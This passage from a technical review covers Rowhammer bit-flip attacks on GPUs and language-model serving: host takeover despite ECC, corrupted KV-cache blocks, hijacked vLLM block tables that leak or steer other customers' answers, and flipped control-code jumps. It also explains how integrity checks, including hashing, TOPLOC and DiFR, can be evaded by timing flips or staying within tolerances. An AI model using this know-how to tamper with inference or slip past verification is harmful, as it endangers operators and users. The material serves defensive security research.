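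The attack flipped bits in page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory a program may use, rather than in a model's weights. It started from an ordinary program on a card that no one else was using and gained full administrator rights on the host computer. An attacker with such rights can replace a model's weights, the stored signatures and the program that compares them, so the checks on weights described earlier would no longer help. The paper doesn't demonstrate this replacement.

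A silent error was the easier route, but the researchers also succeeded with errors that the hardware had detected:

| | Silent error | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found on the A6000 | 1 | 94 |
| Errors suitable for the attack | 1 | 26 |
| What the hardware records | a corrected error | an uncorrectable error |
| What happens to the program | it keeps running | it stops after about 10 ms |
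| Takeover of the host with memory isolation on | yes | not shown |

Memory isolation here means the IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a graphics card can reach. It is off by default on many systems.

The second route works because programs on the card can keep running and using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds after the card detects an uncorrectable error. The steps that gave the researchers control of the host took less than one millisecond, so they already had administrator rights when the card shut down, and they kept them afterwards.

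For a model's weights, the same delay would usually be harmless. Guo and colleagues measured 17 milliseconds for the small classifier ResNet-20 to process one image, so if the system stopped within 10 milliseconds, the corrupted weights would affect at most one answer. For page tables, the delay may make the alarm useless, because a single use of a wrong entry can be enough for the attack to succeed.

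An attacker can also benefit from errors that the memory detects but cannot correct. On the tested cards, one uncorrectable error ends every running program and requires a reset. With a typical cloud repair time of 0.3 hours, an attacker who causes about one such error an hour makes the machine unavailable for roughly five and a half hours a day. The card also replaces each faulty row with a spare, and each bank has eight spares. The A6000 marked itself as defective after the ninth error in one bank, which took less than 18 hours to reach. Lin and colleagues note that an owner could misuse this to get a free replacement.

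### What the operator can watch

Corrected errors may give a better warning than uncorrectable ones. On the A6000 with ECC off, the most effective data pattern produced about 1,500 flips an hour. If a similar number occurs with ECC on, the hardware makes over a thousand corrections for every error it can't repair. An operator who monitors the count of corrected errors should notice them long before four days have passed.

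The card's counter limits this method because, according to Lin and colleagues, it becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops increasing. At 1,500 errors an hour, it would reach that point within a few hours. An operator who reads it once a week would see a high number but couldn't tell how many errors had occurred after that point. The count of replaced rows is no substitute, because silent errors don't trigger a replacement. The paper leaves a full study of monitoring to future work, so the method has no measured detection rate or false-alarm rate.

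NVIDIA changed its advice after GPUThor. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a security team for shared research computing, NVIDIA now advises operators to keep ECC on but not to treat it as complete protection by itself. They should also turn on memory isolation, review who shares a card, and monitor corrected and uncorrected errors, unexpected resets and row replacements. A driver update alone doesn't fix the problem. NVIDIA says that properly configured isolation can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. The experiment supports this for reported errors, but with the silent error, the researchers took over the host even with the IOMMU on.

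Stronger codes would help. Lin and colleagues suggest codes that can correct a whole failed chip, which NVIDIA's researchers had judged impractical for graphics memory. Other proposals prevent flips by tracking how often each row is activated, but they require new memory hardware.

### Which hardware the tests cover

The demonstrations with ECC on a graphics card come from one team and one A6000. With ECC off, several teams have flipped bits on that model, so the underlying weakness is well established. Results for other hardware are mixed:

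| Graphics cards | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | GDDR6 | flips with ECC off; not tested with ECC on |
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | flips with ECC off; takeover with ECC on |
| RTX 3060 | GDDR6 | flips reported by the North Carolina and Georgia Tech team |
| A10, L4, L40, RTX 3080 Mobile, newer Ada workstation cards | GDDR6 | no flips with GPUThor |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | no flips with GPUThor |
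| A30 | HBM2 | no flips with GPUThor |
| A100 | HBM | no flips with GPUHammer |

On each card where GPUThor produced no flips, the researchers tested only one gigabyte of memory. Those cards may be safe, or they may need a different attack. GPUHammer produced only 23 flips on the A4000 and 19 on the A4500, but GPUThor produced over 18,000 on each, so a card that resists one attack can still be vulnerable to another. Testing many samples is also expensive because researchers can't swap a graphics card's memory chips the way they swap ordinary memory modules.

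No one in these studies has flipped bits in the HBM memory of the large data-centre cards on which companies train and run most big models. Lin and colleagues argue that the A100 would still be at risk from triple flips because its code offers the same guarantee. Their reasoning about the code is sound, but it assumes flips that their experiments didn't produce. The A100 and its successors can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, which would protect other customers from crashes but not from silent errors. Newer memory types add another code inside the chip, but attacks on DDR5 main memory have already succeeded despite such a code.

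The researchers plan to release their attack code on 15 November 2026, according to The Next Web. Other teams will then find it easier to repeat the test with ECC on, especially on an A5000, the only card that showed triple flips with ECC off.

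## Tampering with traces and other data that a weight check does not read

Besides the weights, a server running a language model needs the keys and values of text it has already processed, tables that record where those keys and values are stored, and program code that controls what the graphics processor does next. A bit flip in any of these can corrupt an answer without changing any weights, so even a perfect weight check would miss it.

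In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested LM-Fix, a defence that detects and repairs altered weights. LM-Fix found and restored all four weight bits they flipped in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. When they instead flipped one bit in the serving program's code, LM-Fix didn't prevent the model's perplexity from rising about 37,000-fold.

### One flip in a shared cache block

To produce the next token, a language model uses the cached keys to compute how much attention each earlier token gets, then adds up the cached values in those proportions. A bit flip in a value therefore changes the numbers being added, while a flip in a key changes the proportions.

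The serving program vLLM stores these numbers in blocks of 16 tokens and shares the blocks between requests by default. It never rewrites a finished block, but the hardware does not prevent the block from changing. Blocks that many requests use can stay in memory indefinitely.

Yamamoto and Matsuura used software to flip one bit at a time in the values of shared cache blocks. They assumed an attacker who can flip any bit, which nobody has yet shown on real memory for long-lived shared blocks. They tested Qwen3-8B with its cache in bfloat16. Every request began with the same instructions, about 103 tokens long, which filled six shared blocks. They ran 150 trials for each of the 16 bit positions, with 2 to 32 requests at a time, and compared the answers with those from before the flip. The model always output the most likely token, and 60 control trials without a flip gave identical answers,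 so any change came from the flip.

| Flipped bit | Average share of answers that changed | Trials with at least one changed answer | Trials that ended in nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest mantissa bit | 19.8% | 64.0% | 0 of 150 |
| top mantissa bit | 42.7% | 88.0% | 0 of 150 |
| sign bit | 45.9% | 89.3% | 0 of 150 |
| second-highest exponent bit | 54.2% | 92.7% | 24 of 150 |
| top exponent bit | 91.9% | 100% | 127 of 150 |

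For 13 of the 16 positions, fewer than 1% of trials produced nonsense. The altered answers usually read normally, as when "Helium" became "Oxygen" in a list of example atoms. An alarm for repetitive or garbled text would therefore miss most of the changes.

Flipping the lowest bit changes a number by less than 1% but altered a fifth of the answers, probably because two tokens sometimes have almost the same score. A tiny change can then switch which token is chosen, and all the later text builds on that token. Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how much the text differed, not how often it became wrong. After lowest-bit flips, the answers scored 0.99 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The experiment shows that flips in the cache readily change answers, but not how much harm the changes do.

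The damage also stayed within one group of requests. In 120 further trials, half the requests used a second set of instructions stored in different blocks, and the answers to those requests never changed. This makes the attack harder to notice from overall quality figures. If 2% of a service's requests use the affected instructions and 40% of the answers to those requests change, only 0.8% of all answers change.

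In each of 240 runs on two models, the researchers flipped one bit and then sent 100 requests in a row, and the effect did not fade. A flip in the top mantissa bit changed about half of the answers throughout, and a flip in the top exponent bit changed 91% of them on Qwen3-8B and all of them on the other model. The corrupted block was still in the cache at the end of every run, so the number of altered answers grew with the number of requests.

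### What hashing the blocks achieves

The hash check that Yamamoto and Matsuura added to vLLM detected all 120 flips in their test and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without a flip. With 95% confidence limits, the miss rate could still be as high as 2.5% and the false-alarm rate as high as 0.1%. But in practice SHA-256 reveals any flip in the bytes it hashes, so these trials mainly test whether the program hashes the right bytes at the right time.

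An informed attacker would gain more from choosing when to flip a bit than from choosing which bit to flip. The check runs when vLLM schedules a request, so a flip just afterwards can still affect one batch of requests before the next check. A new block can also be used briefly before the program stores its hash. The check covers only blocks that vLLM reuses, so it doesn't protect the keys and values that a request builds up for its own text, which are the target of an earlier attack called CacheTrap.

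The check had a negligible measured effect on speed. The model produced 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference within the measurement noise. But the requests ran one at a time, on a machine whose main processor and graphics processor share memory. An ordinary server would first have to copy each block from the graphics card to the main processor. Each block in this model takes up 2.25 MiB, so a server handling 100 requests a second, each with the same six shared blocks, would have to copy and hash about 1.4 GB every second. Hashing on the graphics card would avoid the copying and shorten the time between check and use, but the researchers haven't built that version.

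They offered their patch to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026. The maintainers declined it because they didn't consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

### An intact block in the wrong place

vLLM finds a request's cached data through a block table, which lists the number of the memory block that holds each 16-token piece of text. Changing an entry from 2 to 6 takes a single flip. The model then reads block 6, which may belong to another customer. Neither block has changed, so a hash of the contents would match in both cases, as would a signature of the weights.

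*BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) describes two uses for such a flip. Flipping a bit in an entry for the attacker's own request can make the answer reveal text from another customer's request. Flipping one in an entry for the victim's request can let the attacker's text steer the victim's answer.

They studied the second case with 248 patient questions for a medical service, seven models and an attacker who had described harmless symptoms. Five other language models judged the answers. Depending on the model and the judge, between 5.2% and 41.1% of the altered answers recommended less urgent care than before and still seemed to fit the patient's question. The effect is clear, but its size is uncertain because the judges often disagreed. For one small Llama model, one judge put the share at 5.2% and another at 31.9%.

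Wang and colleagues also changed the table with real Rowhammer flips, on a desktop computer that ran the model on its main processor. They made 20 attempts of up to 90 minutes each. They read the victim's text in 3 of 10 attempts and altered the victim's answer in 8 of the other 10. However, they used privileged software to put the table in a suitable part of memory and paused the server while flipping bits, help that an ordinary attacker would lack. In separate tests without that software, the table ended up in the right place in only 36 of 302 tries. They haven't shown the attack on a graphics processor's memory.

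This target also shows that random flips can be a misleading test. Each table entry has 32 bits, but with 512 blocks, as in the physical experiment, a valid block number uses only the lowest nine. A check that tests only whether the number is in the valid range would catch 23 of the 32 possible single-bit flips in an entry, or 72%, but none of the nine that change it to another valid block number.

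The defence that Wang and colleagues evaluated keeps a second record of the block numbers that the server assigned, and compares each entry with it before use. The maintainers of vLLM, who had declined the earlier patch, accepted this problem as a vulnerability and wrote a similar fix. The maintainers of Sonar, a related serving program, did the same. Both fixes stopped the corruptions that the researchers tried, and normal runs finished without trouble. The comparison slows the model down, but the researchers don't measure by how much.

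Comparing two copies reveals any single flip, but an attacker who flips the same bit in both would evade the check. That requires two suitable memory cells in exactly the right places. Operators can also give each customer a separate copy of the serving program with its own cache. A wrong block number then can't lead to another customer's data, but customers can no longer share blocks or batches.

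### Code that chooses what to run

Many servers compile a model into faster code while it is in use and reuse that code for later requests. At each step, a program on the main processor checks whether one of these compiled versions fits the current request, then sends the work to the graphics processor. The *JITterFlip* attack targets this program and does not change the compiled code.

Such decisions often depend on a conditional jump, an instruction that sends the program to one of two places depending on a test. Flipping one bit can reverse the condition. If the program then fails to send some of the work to the graphics processor, the output becomes gibberish. If it wrongly rejects a compiled version that fits, the model may produce the same answer much more slowly.

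Wang and colleagues produced both effects with a single Rowhammer flip on a desktop computer without ECC. The flip was in main memory, while the four models ran on a graphics card, so protecting the card's memory would not have helped. The slow route increased request times from about one second to between 76 and 107 seconds without changing any tokens in the answers.

The relevant code contains 36,861 conditional jumps. For each effect, the researchers tested the 20 jumps that their analysis ranked highest, and found five that caused gibberish and ten that caused severe delays. Three sets of 20 randomly chosen jumps contained none that caused either effect. Those 60 harmless flips are still compatible with up to about 5% of all jumps, or more than 1,800, being dangerous.

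Like LM-Fix, the weight defence FaR failed to stop these flips. It rewires a model to make it less sensitive to altered weights. The table shows the results on Qwen3-0.6B, with flips injected by software.

| Defence | Result with flipped weights | Perplexity after one code flip | Response time after another code flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | perplexity doubles after 2 flips | 35,831 times as high | 188 times as long |
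| FaR | perplexity doubles only after 6 flips | 35,831 times as high | 206 times as long |
| LM-Fix | all 4 flips found and repaired | 37,429 times as high | 184 times as long |

A check that looks only at the answers can't detect the delay, because the answers are correct. A limit on response time would easily catch a hundredfold slowdown, though a busy server might also exceed a tight limit. BitShield, which protects both weights and code in compiled classifiers, doesn't cover this controlling program. Wang and colleagues propose timing alarms, duplicated jumps and integrity checks on the code, but they haven't tested any of them.

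Code should be easier to check than cached data because the controlling program is the same on every machine running the same software version. A defender can therefore compute its signature in advance, as with weights. The check has to read the copy in memory, since Rowhammer leaves the file on disk unchanged.

### Hashing a record and repeating the computation

A hash of a finished trace reveals later changes to it, but not errors that were already there when the run ended. To find those, a verifier has to repeat the computation with intact weights and compare the results. This is faster than generating the answer because the verifier already has the finished text and can process all its tokens at once. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put the speed advantage at three to five times. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a training run on computers belonging to many participants,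 reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation.

The repeated computation rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because rounding makes the order of additions matter. For example, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, because each sum is rounded back down, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Graphics processors usually keep running sums in a more precise format, which reduces the differences but doesn't remove them.

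The order of additions depends on the type of graphics processor, the software and the number of requests processed together. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that always chose the most likely token gave 80 different answers when it was sent the same question 1,000 times. Software that keeps the order constant can make results repeat exactly on identical hardware, and the verifier can then require an exact match. With mixed hardware, the check has to allow some difference between results.

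That tolerance limits what the check can detect. Rounding can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and so can a flip in the lowest bit of a cached value. A verifier that accepts changes caused by rounding will therefore sometimes have to accept changes caused by a flip. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation need no such tolerance, but they are far too slow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one existing system would need about 23 days to generate the proof for a 2,000-token answer.

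### Detection rates with a tolerance

TOPLOC records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. Ong and colleagues chose the largest values because rounding affects them least. The verifier recomputes these activations and compares the exponents and mantissas separately. It raises an alarm if more than 38 exponents don't match, or if the mean or median difference in the mantissas is too large.

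| What differs between the original run and the check | Mismatched exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of graphics processors | at most 20 |
| Software for the attention calculation | at most 28 |
| Hidden instructions added to the prompt | at least 67 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

In these tests, TOPLOC detected every alteration and raised no false alarms, partly because Ong and colleagues set the thresholds after analysing the errors from some of the same tests. The alterations were also large. A bit flip that caused only 30 exponent mismatches and small mantissa differences would pass, and the researchers expect slight changes to the weights or the prompt to be much harder to detect.

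DiFR offers one check based on the answer's tokens and another based on activations. The token check uses the fact that a model usually picks each token partly at random, by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they get the same noise. The verifier then calculates

$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t),$$

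where $\ell_i$ is the verifier's score for token $i$, $g_i$ is the noise, $T$ is the temperature setting, which controls how strongly the noise counts, and $t$ is the token in the provider's answer. If both choose the same token, $\delta$ is zero. If the verifier's totals are 12.31 for "Helium" and 12.30 for the provider's "Oxygen", $\delta$ is 0.01, which rounding could explain. A difference of 3 would be very suspicious.

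More than 98% of tokens match in honest runs, so the verifier averages $\delta$ over many tokens. The activation check compares compressed activations instead and needs far fewer tokens:

| Alteration | Token check | Activation check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits | about 300 tokens | 2 tokens |
| Cached keys and values stored in 8 bits | about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens | about 4 to 20 tokens |

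Karvonen and colleagues found that, with these sample sizes, the checks separated altered from honest runs almost perfectly at false-alarm rates of up to 1%. When honest runs came from several types of hardware, the token check did not reliably detect two smaller changes on one model: a slightly higher temperature, and a simulated bug that picked one of the two most likely tokens at random 1% of the time. Giving more weight to rare large differences restored good results.

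Averaging works well for detecting alterations that affect a whole service, but it can hide one that affects a single token. The verifier always feeds the provider's own text into the model, so after one wrong token, the rest of the answer usually matches again. The setting that worked best for detecting altered weights also caps $\delta$ at the level that one honest token in 1,000 exceeds. A batch of 5,000 honest tokens therefore contains about five at the cap, and a brief fault that changes one token would add only a sixth.

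### Adversaries who stay within the limits

An activation check can fail completely against a dishonest provider. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the provider could write any text, run the correct model on it, and record activations that match perfectly. The record would prove only that the activations correspond to the text, not that the model generated it.

In another test, a provider used cheaper, less precise computation and adjusted the temperature to hide it. A simpler check, based on the average likelihood the model assigns to each token, then performed almost no better than chance. DiFR's token check still detected the cheating. But the provider had tuned the temperature against the simpler check, so the result is only weak evidence of how DiFR would perform against an adversary who optimises against it.

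*TAO* (2025) considers an adversary who knows the verifier's error limits. The verifier sets these limits by measuring how much each operation's results normally differ between devices. The adversary adds small errors to chosen operations, trying to change the final decision while keeping every difference within its limit. Normal differences were typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ and didn't build up systematically through the layers, so *TAO* argues that a successful attack would have to coordinate many tiny errors.

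Changing a model's decision without being noticed is easier for a provider who controls the whole computation than for an outsider with a few bit flips. Flipping any one of the lowest four bits of a 32-bit number just above 1 changes it by less than 10⁻⁶, which would usually go unnoticed. But a single flip usually has to make a larger change to alter the decision, unless two answers are nearly tied.

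Checking a random sample of traces takes less computation than checking all of them. *INTELLECT-2* relies on this sampling to keep participants honest, since they lose rewards if a check fails. This deters participants who would cheat repeatedly, but an outsider who flips bits in a participant's memory has no rewards to lose and may need to alter only one result, which a random sample could miss.

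None of these trace checks has a reported detection rate for bit flips chosen by search. The tests of TOPLOC and DiFR change the model, prompt, number format or sampling settings, while *TAO*'s adversary adds errors directly to intermediate results. A suitable test would search for flips that change a chosen answer while keeping the recorded activations within the tolerance, then count the flips needed.
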